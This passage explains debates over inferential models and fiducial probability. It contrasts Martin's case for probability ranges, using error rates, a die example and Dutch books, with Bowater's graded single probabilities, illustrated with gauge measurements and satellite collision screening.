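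An older proposal uses the relative likelihood as the contour, but Martin objects that this does not control error rates. The objection matters most when there are many unknowns. With ten unknown means, each measured once by the gauge, the true values have a relative likelihood below 0.05 in 82% of samples.

The theory is still developing. Liu illustrates it with data on coaching at eight schools, but treats the average effect as known and leaves the full problem for later work. Martin's direct method of computing a contour needs a separate simulation for every candidate value. His faster method approximates the contour's level sets with ellipses.

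### One number or two

Martin defends ranges with the example of a die. Someone who knows that the die is fair gives each face a probability of 1/6. Martin finds it unacceptable for someone who knows nothing about how the die is weighted or labelled to give the same answer. Ranges also protect against Dutch books. If the user of an inferential model pays no more than its lower probability for a ticket and sells for no less than its upper probability, no set of bets on the parameter can guarantee them a loss. This protection covers only bets placed after the data are in, whereas the argument for conditionalisation concerns bets placed partly before and partly after.

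Applying Bayes' theorem to every possible prior would not work, because someone who starts with a probability range of 0 to 1 for every statement ends with the same range, no matter how much data they see. Inferential models learn from data only because they do not update by Bayes' theorem.

Bowater prefers to give each event a single probability and grade the strength of that probability. On this view, a range is an awkward way to express a weak probability, and it loses useful information. A customer can weigh a 61% chance against the cost of rejecting the part, but a range of 33% to 100% may leave the decision open. Lindley made a similar complaint about upper and lower probabilities.

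A grade of strength does not limit errors. Bowater rates the fiducial distribution for the gauge almost as highly as a physical probability, because the gauge's error is well understood. Tracking errors can be just as well understood, so by the same reasoning the 99.5% probability of a safe pass would be strong, even for satellites about to collide. Bowater could reply that 99.5% is a fair opinion for someone who knows nothing else, and that error rates over other cases are irrelevant. That reply would be hard to accept for an operator who screens thousands of passes a year and relies on the system to warn of the few that end in a collision.
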